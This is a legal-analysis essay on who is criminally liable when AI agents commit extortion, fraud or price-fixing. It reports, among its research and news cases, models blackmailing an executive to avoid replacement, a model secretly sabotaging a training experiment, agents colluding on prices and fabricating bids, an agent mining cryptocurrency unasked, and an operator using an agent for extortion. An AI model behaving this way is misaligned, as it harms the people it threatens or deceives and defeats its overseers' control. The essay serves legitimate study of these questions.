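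In England the charge would be blackmail. Under section 21 of the *Theft Act 1968*, a person commits the offence if he "makes any unwarranted demand with menaces" in order to gain something, for himself or someone else, or to cause a loss. Three of these elements are fairly clear. The operator wanted money, the notes contained menaces, and he could hardly have believed that publishing stolen files was a proper way to back up a demand. It is harder to say who "makes" the demand if the agent wrote and sent a note that the operator never read.

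The Court of Appeal's decision in *R v Lambert* (2009) helps support this view. A man telephoned the grandmother of someone who owed him money, pretended to be her grandson and told her that kidnappers had tied him up and wanted £5,000. His lawyer argued that he was posing as a victim and had not threatened to do anything himself. The court dismissed the appeal because he had made the demand, and it was irrelevant who would carry out the threat. The judges added that when a real hostage passes on a kidnapper's terms, the demand is the kidnapper's and not the hostage's. Likewise, the operator can be the one demanding money even when the agent chooses the words.

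In *R v Pogmore* (2017), a Court of Appeal case, a balloon pilot in dispute with his former company had emailed threats to its directors from Nepal. To decide whether English courts could try him, the judges went back to *Treacy*, a 1971 House of Lords case about a blackmail letter posted on the Isle of Wight to someone in West Germany. They accepted that a blackmailer can make a demand even if it never reaches the victim. They also held that English courts can try someone who sends a demand into England or Wales from abroad. If any GTG-2002 victim was in England or Wales, jurisdiction would therefore not depend on where the operator lived or where the agent's computers were.

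The victim, then, need not have read the demand, but neither case settles whether the blackmailer must have read it. Section 21 doesn't require him to know the sum, and it makes the nature of what he demands immaterial. It also gives a reason to treat the operator, rather than the agent, as the maker of the demand, because whether a demand is unwarranted depends on the beliefs of "the person making it". That wording assumes a maker who can hold beliefs about what is reasonable and proper, and in GTG-2002 the operator is the only such person in law. If he ordered the agent to send ransom demands, an English court would probably hold that he made them, even if he never read them.

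### Letting the agent choose

The best objection to the tool view is that a tool does not choose the victim. A burglar decides which door to open with a crowbar, but an agent that scans thousands of systems and selects a hospital has made a choice that the operator did not make and may not have been able to predict. Just Security sees little change in users' liability but concedes that generative AI blurs the line between a tool and an independent actor.

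The objection has support in the law of causation. When a responsible adult makes a free and informed choice, courts often refuse to treat whoever made that choice possible as having caused the result. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man was not guilty of manslaughter after he prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. If the agent's choice of the hospital is enough like a human choice, the same reasoning might protect the operator.

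Defenders of the tool view reply that the operator decided to let the agent choose. If the bookkeeper shut her eyes and picked a restaurant by sticking a pin in a list, she would still be to blame for the choice. They also consider *Kennedy* a poor fit, because the man who injected himself was a responsible person deciding what to do with his own body. An agent has no legal responsibility, so the court has no one else to hold responsible for the choice.

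But a pin is too simple a comparison, because it can't work out which owner is about to sell and would pay to avoid a scandal. Dogs are a better one. Just Security recounts *People v. Knoller* (2007), a California case in which two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of an apartment building. Their owner had received repeated warnings, knew of about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people and other animals, and admitted that she wasn't strong enough to hold them. She didn't choose the victim, but a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge, but the California Supreme Court held that she could be guilty of it if she had been aware of endangering someone's life.

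*Knoller* shows that a defendant can be held responsible for harm to a victim that something else chose. But the charge in that case required only awareness of a danger to life. Extortion requires an intent to extort, and an operator does not have that intent merely because he knows his agent is unpredictable.

The reply is therefore convincing when the operator wanted an extortion and left the details open, as in GTG-2002. He used the agent because it was good at finding victims and working out how much to demand, and he can't disown its choices on the grounds that it did the job well. The reply is weaker if he set a vague or lawful goal and the agent chose extortion as a way to reach it, because then he chose neither the crime nor its details. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of the documented extortions happened this way.

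### Pleading that the AI acted alone

A defendant might still try to use the objection as a defence, but California has banned one version of that argument. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed a plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The defendant may still offer evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and the fault of others.

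The law does not apply in criminal cases. Its title includes the phrase "relating to civil actions", it adds a section to the Civil Code, and the office of its author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, describes it as binding "civil defendants". A Californian company could rely on it when suing an extortionist for its losses, but a prosecutor could not. In a criminal trial, a defendant making the same argument would usually be denying that they did the act or had the required intent, both of which the prosecution has to prove anyway.

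AB 316 was also a precaution, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant succeeding with the argument. It cites Air Canada's failed attempt to persuade a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal made the airline pay C$812.02 to a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

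Utah has a criminal statute that covers this directly. Since May 2024, its courts have been able to convict a person who commits an offence with the aid of generative AI, or who "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes" such a system to commit one, under the Utah Code's *Culpability Generally*. The provision mentions AI explicitly, so a court need not decide whether an AI is a "person". StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) describes the provision as closing a possible gap in the law. The neighbouring section on crimes committed with drones applies only if the defendant controlled the drone at the time. The AI section has no such condition, so an operator could not escape liability on the ground that the agent was running unsupervised.

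Utah's *S.B. 131* also allows a judge at sentencing to treat a defendant's knowing use of AI as an aggravating factor if the AI gave significant or essential help in planning, committing or concealing the crime.

Federal policy also treats AI as a tool. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including people "employing AI agents" to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. The order creates no new offence, so prosecutors still have to prove every element of an existing one against the operator.

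## The view that delegation leaves crimes with no guilty person

The tool view is weakest when the operator never wanted a crime. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to recover six months of unpaid rent. The agent reads the tenant's old posts online, works out that he has a second job his employer doesn't know about, and emails him a threat to tell the employer unless he pays by Friday. The landlord finds out only after the money has arrived. A human debt collector who sent that email would probably have committed blackmail. But the landlord didn't know about the threat or intend one, and the agent cannot be guilty of anything. On the liability-gap view, the tenant has been blackmailed and nobody is guilty of it.

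### Responsibility and control

The argument predates today's agents. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, began from the principle that people can justly be held responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the maker transfers control to the user through the operating manual or through common understanding of how it works. A man who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode.

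Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. Nobody gave a command that caused the delay. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own program since installation, and a system that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be justly responsible for them. Society can either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap". *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) gives "liability gap" as another name for the same problem.

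Matthias treated moral and legal responsibility together, and his examples are accidents rather than crimes. He also conceded in a footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Someone can therefore lack control over a particular act and still be at fault for putting the machine into use. Most proposed remedies rely on that earlier fault.

### The hospital that did not know

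*Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) applies the argument to American criminal law, where "scienter" means a guilty state of mind. In its hypothetical example, a struggling hospital uses an AI agent to assign billing codes to treatments and invoice the federal government. The hospital programs the agent to maximise receipts and avoid breaking the law. After several months, the agent determines that the hospital needs more income to survive and starts choosing codes that inflate the bills.

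Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but the offender must have acted "knowingly and willfully", and nobody at the hospital knew the codes were false. At worst, the staff were negligent in failing to catch them. Prosecuting the hospital itself is not much easier. Peterson and Nolette cite a federal appeals court's statement that a company's guilt "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", and in their example no employee had such intent.

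In a second example, a small trading firm tells its agent to obey securities law, unaware that the agent learned from an edition of the federal code that predates the explicit ban on spoofing. Spoofing means placing bids or offers with the intention of cancelling them, to move the market. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does a great deal of it. Again, no human has the knowledge that the offence requires.

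Both examples depend on genuine and lasting ignorance. American courts commonly treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so an administrator who strongly suspected the codes were false and avoided checking would have a much weaker defence than one who never saw the figures. Anyone who discovered the false codes and left the agent running would knowingly be committing fraud from then on. The gap therefore covers the months before somebody notices, when most of the damage may occur.

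### Krook's scenarios and the people an agent hires

Krook also considers people whom the agent recruits. In his first scenario, an operator tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people through an online platform to register a company and run its meetings. Within weeks the scheme has regular gatherings and a fringe religion to inspire its followers. The operator, who never intended any of this, is shocked on returning.

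There are five scenarios in all, and Krook considers whether each of four actors would be criminally liable:

| Scenario | Operator | AI agent | Provider | People the agent hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pursues a lawful goal by criminal means | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The operator orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
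| Nobody can identify the operator | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several operators instruct the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge or wilful ignorance |
| Many agents instruct one another | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

By his count, only one of the 20 combinations yields clear guilt. Guilt in ten others depends on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and the actor is not liable in the remaining nine.

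The count overstates the gap. Five of the nine are the AI agent itself, which no prosecutor can charge in any scenario. Counting actors one by one can also mislead, because a crime falls into a liability gap only if nobody is guilty of it. An operator who ordered a crime is guilty of it even if the police haven't identified him, so his case is a failure of attribution. The clearest liability gap is in the first scenario, along with any version of the last in which the operator's purpose was lawful.

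Even there, someone the agent hired might be guilty. AI agents advertise jobs for people on a marketplace called RentAHuman. In February 2026 one agent asked for someone to meet "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. In Krook's example of a bank robbery, an agent hires one person to rent a van, another to drive it to an address and a third to teach the operator to pick locks. If these three know nothing about the robbery, they are innocent agents, like the bookkeeper's nephew with his envelope.

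The law can hold the operator responsible for what the hired people did if he planned the robbery, but if he gave the agent a lawful goal, there is nobody above the agent to hold responsible. The hired people may then be the only ones the police can identify, and Krook warns of a strong incentive to find a way to hold them liable.

A commenter on *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that much crime could happen this way without some of the helpers realising what was happening. The commenter adds that human criminals can also hire unwitting helpers, and that this has not become a huge problem. The doubt is reasonable for complicated crimes but weaker for extortion, which may need only one person to post a letter or collect a parcel. Helpers who suspect the truth and choose not to ask may also be guilty through wilful ignorance, which would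 leave fewer crimes with no guilty person.

### Whether agents really turn to crime uninstructed

The practical importance of this view depends largely on how often an agent with a lawful goal would commit a crime. The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, which describes simulations the company ran in 2025 on 16 models from several developers. In the main experiment, each model played "Alex", an agent overseeing email at a fictional company, with instructions to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the fictional company was changing direction and would replace Alex that day with a system that had opposite goals, and that Kyle, the executive responsible, was having an affair.

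The researchers then removed the honest options. Colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive and the rest of the board were unreachable, and his likely successors agreed with him. In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail 96 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers added a little to the prompt, and then in 12 per cent of runs. No model misbehaved when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict of goals.

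These rates describe models with almost no other way to reach their goals, so they can't be read as estimates of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. As an example of the gap, though, the experiment is very clear. The company had given Alex a harmless goal, and the victim was one of its own executives. If the events had been real, no human being would have intended the threat. (The model wanted to stay in operation, not to be paid, so this was coercion rather than extortion for money.)

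The Jerusalem Post reports Anthropic's finding that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmail people in its tests. But a model that passes those tests could still do wrong in other ways without being instructed to. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new failures in simulations with later models from several developers. In one simulation, an agent objected to an AI training experiment that its team had decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 took a covert step in one. Ten other models did nothing covert in a combined 200 runs, though several interfered openly. Because the researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, these numbers, too, are weak evidence about ordinary use.

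A simulated vending-machine business is a fairer test of the instruction "make me lots of money", because nobody designed it to push the agent into crime. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the AI safety company Andon Labs, gave 20 models $500 each and asked them to maximise profit over a simulated year. They gave the agents no instructions about whether to obey the law. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), agents invented company policies to avoid processing returns and fixed prices with their rivals. Three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices.

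Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate. A larger analysis of the same simulation supports this more strongly for the cartels than for the lies. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, classified 2,583 emails that agents sent one another in 20 simulated years. They judged that 12.6 per cent contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats, and found at least one such email in every simulation. About 65 per cent of these flagged emails made false claims, and about 21 per cent involved collusion. The agents' recorded reasoning was available for 218 flagged emails and confirmed wrongful intent in only 33, mostly cases of collusion. In the main analysis, it confirmed intent for none of the false claims, though the researchers had only summaries of the reasoning and may have missed some cases.

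Price-fixing is illegal under American and European competition law, so the simulation does show agents using unlawful means to pursue a lawful goal. The behaviour has persisted in newer models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 in a later run while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

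Real incidents are harder to classify. Krook cites an agent that began mining cryptocurrency while Alibaba was training it, although its developers had not asked for this and the task did not require it. He describes this as illegal hacking. In February 2026 another agent published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, after he rejected the agent's code. Lynch and colleagues say the agent was trying to coerce him into changing his decision. The attack may have defamed him, but it was not extortion for money. Krook mentions no prosecution in either case.

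### Where the gap is narrow

The liability-gap view and the tool view agree that an operator who wanted a crime is guilty. Krook calls this case "straightforward" and holds the operator guilty whether he carried out the last step or ordered an agent or a hired person to do it. This covers the operator of GTG-2002 and anyone else who sets an agent to work on an extortion.

They also agree about an operator who hides his purpose from the agent. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a founder, Marcus, is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000. He asks GPT-5.5, which is working on his laptop, to tidy the accounts, and describes the line recording the payment as outdated. The model removes the line. It also sends investors a distribution figure that the company's lawyer has not approved, and refuses only when Marcus asks it to rewrite the board minutes. Marcus knew what the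 payment was, whatever the model understood. Deceiving the agent does not excuse him, just as lying to the nurse did not excuse the mother in *Michael*.

A harder case is the operator who orders one crime and gets a worse one. Krook thinks the operator would be liable for a more serious crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as a possible outcome. Krook relies on *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1985 decision whose reasoning the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). In England, foresight of the worse crime is now only evidence that the accessory intended to assist it, so the liability gap is somewhat wider than Krook suggests. If an operator orders the theft of some files and the agent then uses them for blackmail, the operator is plainly guilty of the theft-related offences but not necessarily of the blackmail.

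Published experiments may also narrow the gap, because Matthias's argument depends on the machine's behaviour being unforeseeable, and each experiment makes uninstructed misconduct easier to foresee. An operator who has read that profit-seeking agents form cartels can't honestly claim to be surprised when his own agent joins one. But, as with the dogs in *Knoller*, knowing about a danger is not the same as intending the harm, so the landlord would lack the intent to extort, and would not be guilty of blackmail, even if he had known that his agent might threaten the tenant.

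### Proposals to make operators liable

The obvious remedy is to relax the mental element that the prosecution must prove. Peterson and Nolette suggest that, for some offences, legislatures could lower it to gross or ordinary negligence, or remove it altogether. They point to American food and drug law, under which corporate officers can be guilty of a misdemeanour without personally knowing of the violation. Krook would make operators strictly liable for dangers that are common knowledge. His model is England's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does, without proof of fault.

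Krook recognises a weakness in the comparison. Everyone knows that tigers as a species are dangerous, but an agent may never have misbehaved before. If its operator is liable only when he knew it was dangerous, liability again depends on what he could foresee. A more basic objection is that people should not be punished when they are not at fault. The LessWrong commenter considers strict criminal liability "always a bad idea", and Peterson and Nolette note that American courts generally require some personal blameworthiness before the state can imprison anyone.

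Recklessness meets that objection better, because a reckless operator is at fault. Convicting the landlord of blackmail would still be misleading, because people associate blackmail with deliberate threats. A separate, lesser offence of recklessly running an agent that causes serious harm would describe his fault more accurately. Prosecutors would have to prove that he was aware of the risk, which is difficult if he knows little about AI.

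Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that the most straightforward answer may be to hold individual managers responsible for the agents they oversee, on the assumption that the managers will supervise them. He also raised the main objection, that much of the efficiency disappears if a person has to check every decision. Matthias made the same point in 2004 about a machine that diagnoses cancer in places without a specialist, which nobody would need if every machine had an expert to check it. Requiring approval only for critical decisions would preserve more of the efficiency, but Krook argues that it is often unclear which decisions are critical. Sending an email is routine unless the email reveals company secrets or, as in the landlord's case, contains a threat.

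Krook also proposes making it an offence to knowingly defeat an AI system's safeguards. He acknowledges that this could catch researchers with legitimate reasons, although an exemption for authorised testing would partly address that concern. More importantly, the offence would not cover the central case, because the landlord defeated no safeguard. It would mostly catch people who already intend a crime, so it would mainly be useful against operators whose attempts fail or whose larger crime is hard to prove.

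### Companies that use agents

Britain already has a partial model for companies. A large organisation is criminally liable for failing to prevent fraud if an "associated person" commits a specified fraud offence intending to benefit it. Associated persons include employees, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the organisation. Prosecutors do not have to show that any senior manager knew of the fraud, as WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) explains.

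The failure-to-prevent offence might not cover a British version of the hospital example, because it requires an associated person who committed fraud, and an AI agent is not a person in law. Parliament could extend the offence to conduct that would be fraud if a human did it. Utah's AI provision and the federal rule on causing an offence do not require a human perpetrator, but they do require the defendant to have acted intentionally or wilfully. The extended offence would not require intent or wilfulness, which is easier to defend for a company than for a person who may go to prison.

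American prosecutors are also looking at companies' controls. The Justice Department has set up a task force on AI-related enforcement, and Stephen Weiss, a senior department official, said the department must ensure that companies use "vigorous internal controls" so the technology behaves as intended. The memorandum creating the task force imposes no new compliance obligations, according to Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement*.

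Civil law can address some of these cases without new crimes. Peterson and Nolette expect prosecutors to rely more on civil statutes, which usually require a less culpable state of mind and sometimes allow double or triple damages. In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Herbosch argues that tort law needs only targeted refinements to deal with AI agents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes no-fault schemes that compensate victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The landlord's tenant might get his money back under any of these approaches, but nobody would be guilty of threatening him.

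### When a provider could be guilty

Providers are easier to find than operators and usually have more money. Nearly twenty years after his paper, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

Existing criminal law makes it hard to convict the company that provides the AI. Just Security explains that offences usually require the principal to have acted knowingly or wilfully, and the unpredictability of generative AI arguably protects the companies that create it. Convicting a provider as an accessory is no easier, because a model with countless lawful uses is poor evidence that its provider intended an unlawful one. A provider can also argue that an operator who defeated its safeguards broke the chain of causation. Krook would allow that argument only when the attack on the safeguards was sophisticated, so that companies could not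 benefit from having weak ones.

The case for complicity is stronger when a provider knows what a particular customer is doing. Anthropic knows from its experiments that its models could blackmail people, but this general knowledge is not enough. English law requires an accessory to know the "essential matters" of the offence, a test that Krook takes from *Johnson v Youden* (1950). If a provider's monitoring revealed an extortion under way on one account and the provider kept serving that account for the fees, it would know the essential matters, and an English prosecutor could argue that it was intentionally assisting. An American prosecutor would typically also have to show that the provider wanted the extortion to succeed, and a monthly subscription would be weak evidence of that.

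A provider might reply that it only failed to act. Krook notes that the common law is reluctant to punish omissions, though it can hold someone liable for failing to use a power to control the offender, as when a car's owner sits beside a dangerous driver. He thinks a provider is too far from the conversation for the comparison to hold. But a company that keeps running the model for someone it knows is an extortionist is still providing him a service, which weakens its claim that it only failed to act.

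An English court came close to the issue in *R v Chail* (2023), where a man armed himself with a crossbow and set out to kill the Queen. A chatbot on the Replika app had called his plan "very wise". The judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Krook notes that the judge did not focus on the liability of the company behind the app.

Krook would create new offences for providers. Courts could infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as the High Court of Australia did in *Productivity Partners* (2024). A company that released an agent with hardly any testing might then count as reckless even if no single employee was. He also sees a case for strict liability where agents endanger society as a whole, by analogy with chemical plants that pollute rivers. But providers don't know how to prevent every failure, and people still find ways around safeguards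 after two decades of research. Strict liability would therefore punish careful companies along with careless ones, unless the offence allowed a defence for reasonable precautions.

Other proposals aim to prevent the crime. *Law-Following AI* (2025) argues for designing agents to obey the law, and Krook suggests that providers could have a legal duty to do so. The hospital in Peterson and Nolette's example had already told its agent not to break the law, so an instruction alone would not satisfy such a duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes an approach that would give companies immunity from liability in return for outside audits and disclosure. If that immunity extended to criminal charges, it would widen the gap but improve the chance of catching dangerous behaviour before an agent reaches the public.

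## The view that the agent's own conduct should count in law

The landlord's agent found something the tenant wanted to hide, threatened to reveal it and set a deadline. If a person had done this, it would be strong evidence of intent to extort. Under the tool view and the liability-gap view, the agent's conduct doesn't count, because only the intentions of the people involved matter. Some scholars think the law should give that conduct weight. Some would use it to establish the fault of the people behind the agent, and others would direct sanctions at the agent itself.

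### Intent as a legal device

In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) begin with how courts already handle intent. Judges and juries cannot look into anyone's mind, so they infer intent from conduct and sometimes assign it to someone who may not have had it. In the Virginia case of *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and behaviour reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Criminal courts care more about the defendant's real state of mind, but even they treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge and convict companies, which have no minds.

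Gervais and Nay conclude that intent is a tool for deciding which promises are binding, who deserves blame and which risks need closer control. On their view, whether a machine can really intend anything matters less than whether treating its conduct as intentional serves one of those purposes.

Supporters of this view treat it as separate from the question of legal status. A court can treat an AI system's conduct as somebody's intentional act without making the system a legal person, with rights and duties of its own. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), for example, a US appeals court treated an algorithm's recommendations as TikTok's own expressive conduct, without treating the algorithm as a person. As a result, the company lost its statutory immunity for content posted by others. Decisions about insurance, regulation and compensation can also go ahead without settling what an AI system is.

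Gervais and Nay argue that legally recognising a system's intent would not make it a legal person, as critics might claim, because intent is imputed one doctrine at a time. If a system's conduct counts as intentional in a negligence or product liability case, it does not follow that the system has a guilty mind in a criminal case, or a right to own property or sue. They also note that the liability of animals' keepers does not depend on what the animal intended, and they consider an AI agent an easier case because identifiable people designed its goals.

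They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional:

- autonomy and initiative: how far the agent chose its own means, without a person controlling it at the time;
- goal persistence: whether it kept to the same goal and changed its approach when something blocked it;
- inducement of reliance: whether its designers built it to win people's trust;
- opacity: whether anyone, including the designers, can reconstruct why it acted as it did;
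- deployment context: whether it was working in a sensitive field such as finance or healthcare, or among vulnerable people such as children.

Two experiments support the first two factors. In one, an agent had to build a small web service while the software around it failed in randomly varied ways. In 50 trials it often changed its method and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. They invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions, which suggests that an agent bargaining over a ransom might bluff without being told to. But two tasks are weak evidence about agents in general, and Claude Code designed, ran and first evaluated the experiments with little human steering.

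### Reading fault from how the agent works

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, offer courts a more detailed way to trace responsibility from an agent to a person. Their "permeable" legal fiction is meant to let a court look through the agent to the choices of those who built and used it, whereas corporate personhood can hide the people behind a company. They use three features of the agent as proxies for three elements of human fault.

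On this view, the system's goal-directedness substitutes for intent, so a court would look at what the developer set the system to maximise. A developer that rewards a model for getting round copyright protection shows an intent to infringe. One that tells it to maximise users' engagement whatever the consequences, and foreseeably harms some of them, looks reckless or negligent.

If an AI system's logs contain a prediction that an action would probably cause harm, its developer can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it. Mukherjee and Chang would treat the developer as having constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge the law assumes because the person ought to have had it. They would extend this to risks described in the training data, which is harder to accept for a model trained on much of the internet, because almost every risk is described there somewhere.

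On this view, safety design takes the place of the care expected of a person. The test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who held that a person is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Suppose a filter would cost $20,000 and prevent a 1 per cent chance of a $5 million loss. The expected loss is $50,000, so leaving out the filter is careless.

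Mukherjee and Chang divide the blame using a graph. Its points are people, companies and AI agents, and its arrows are the instructions, design choices and actions that connect them. The court gives each arrow a heavy, moderate or light weight, depending on how far it advanced a harmful goal, how foreseeable the harm was and how careless the choice was. Agents appear on the graph but can't be liable, so the blame passes back to the people and companies whose arrows lead to them.

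In Mukherjee and Chang's example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and it launches further agents that copy protected material on a large scale. If the developer had put speed ahead of legal compliance and ignored its own test results, the developer's arrow is heavy and the user's is light. If the user had told CreatorBot to get round a competitor's access restrictions, the user's arrow is heavy too. The weights remain matters of judgement, and Mukherjee and Chang expect judges and juries to argue over them. The graph is mainly useful for showing everyone's choices together.

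Counting the agent's own conduct would correct a tendency to blame whichever person was nearest. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the safety driver was charged and pleaded guilty to endangerment.

### An agent that ranks victims and drafts threats

Suppose two men, Doyle and Marsh, each buy client files from a bankrupt accountancy firm and hand them to an AI agent. Doyle tells his agent to demand money from the clients and threaten to publish their accounts. Marsh tells his agent only to make as much money as it can from the files, expecting it to sell a mailing list. Both agents rank the clients by ability to pay, draft a threat to each of the top ten and send it. The provider's own tests had shown that the model sometimes threatens people, but the provider relied on a weak filter to prevent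 this.

Under Gervais and Nay's factors, the threats look intentional. Each agent chose its victims and its means, and it would have shown persistence if it answered a refusal with a sterner letter. Gervais and Nay also name finance as a sensitive field. Reliance matters little because the victims were frightened rather than trusting, and how opaque the agents' conduct is depends on what records survive. In a civil case, Marsh would therefore struggle to present the threats as a malfunction.

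In criminal law, Gervais and Nay would not let a court attribute the agent's apparent intent to a person. Doyle is guilty because of his own intent. Marsh is reckless if he knew that his agent might well threaten people, and a court could treat him as having known that it was doing so if he suspected it and deliberately avoided checking. The provider may also be reckless if it knew the risk and released a model into a sensitive field without adequate safeguards. Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could create endangerment offences for reckless deployment, which would apply even if no one was harmed, but they want criminal law to remain a last resort after civil liability and regulation.

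In Mukherjee and Chang's graph, Doyle's arrow is heavy because he supplied the harmful goal, while Marsh's is light. The provider's is heavy in both cases because of its test results and weak filter. If the filter had been strong and Doyle had deliberately defeated it, the provider could argue that it should not be held responsible for his act. If neither reasonable testing nor the model's own warnings had revealed the danger, the provider would not be at fault. Mukherjee and Chang insist that their method is not strict liability.

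Neither approach makes Marsh or the provider guilty of extortion, which still requires intent. The victims do gain a stronger civil claim and perhaps a prosecution for a lesser offence.

### Personal guilt and the example of companies

A court could close the gap completely by treating the agent's intent as Marsh's own. But it would then convict him of making deliberate threats he never thought of, when he chose only to run an agent with a careless instruction.

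Companies seem to offer a precedent. American courts treat an employee's crime as the company's if the employee committed it in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Some go further, as when a federal appeals court in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. The bank could therefore be found to know something that no single employee did. Mukherjee and Chang compare an agent's built-in goals to company policy, as evidence of how much risk the organisation would tolerate.

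The precedent does not extend to Marsh's case. Corporate guilt still requires a guilty human being, as Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge, and there isn't one here or in the hospital example. *Bank of New England* loosens that requirement for knowledge, but the knowledge in that case still came from people. The consequences also differ, since a convicted company pays a fine and Marsh might go to prison.

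Gervais and Nay largely accept the objection. They see no problem with treating the same conduct as intentional in a civil case but not in a criminal one. In criminal law, they use the agent's behaviour only to show what its deployer must have known. Mukherjee and Chang likewise present their method as a way of finding real human fault, and all five of their case studies are civil. These replies preserve the principle that guilt is personal, but they mean the proposals do little to address crimes that require intent, such as extortion.

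Gervais and Nay consider the case for giving an agent's conduct legal weight stronger the further the agent departs from its instructions. But such a departure also makes the conduct weaker evidence of what the operator had in mind. A ranking of victims by ability to pay reveals a good deal about Doyle only because his instruction already called for extortion. In Marsh's case, it may reveal more about the provider's model than about Marsh.

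### Punishing the agent itself

In 2015 a program called Random Darknet Shopper bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Its creators, who were making an art project, gave it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on an online marketplace, and a Swiss gallery exhibited what arrived. The police seized the program and its purchases, then returned everything except the Ecstasy.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) use the episode to ask what should happen when a program does something similar that its developers could not reasonably have foreseen. Hallevy answers that an AI system can be guilty like anyone else if it meets every element of an offence. Abbott and Sarch test this idea on "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it and nobody can identify a human who is criminally to blame.

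They think the case for punishing an AI system is stronger than sceptics allow. Punishment could deter harm and publicly condemn it. A company can face charges when its defective procedures cause harm that no individual's wrongdoing fully explains, and an autonomous system can cause harm in a similar way. The system's lack of a guilty mind would not necessarily rule out punishment, because a court could impute one from the people behind the system, rely on strict liability, or apply a new test of the system's own mental element. The punishment might be formal censure, deactivation or reprogramming, or a penalty on the people and companies that made or used the system.

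Abbott and Sarch nevertheless reject punishing AI. It could confuse people about what guilt means and mislead them about what kind of thing an AI system is. It could also hurt innocent people who own or depend on the system, and encourage demands for AI rights. They think modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits with less disruption.

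### Deterrence without blame

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in 'Hard AI Crime', also want the law to act on the agent, but without blaming it. Their main example, like Peterson and Nolette's second, is a trading agent that turns to spoofing. In 2010 the trader Navinder Sarao used a spoofing program that helped set off a crash in American share prices, and investigators could trace the scheme to him because the program followed his strategy. An agent told only to maximise profit might discover spoofing for itself, and the crime would fall into the liability gap if nobody had intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

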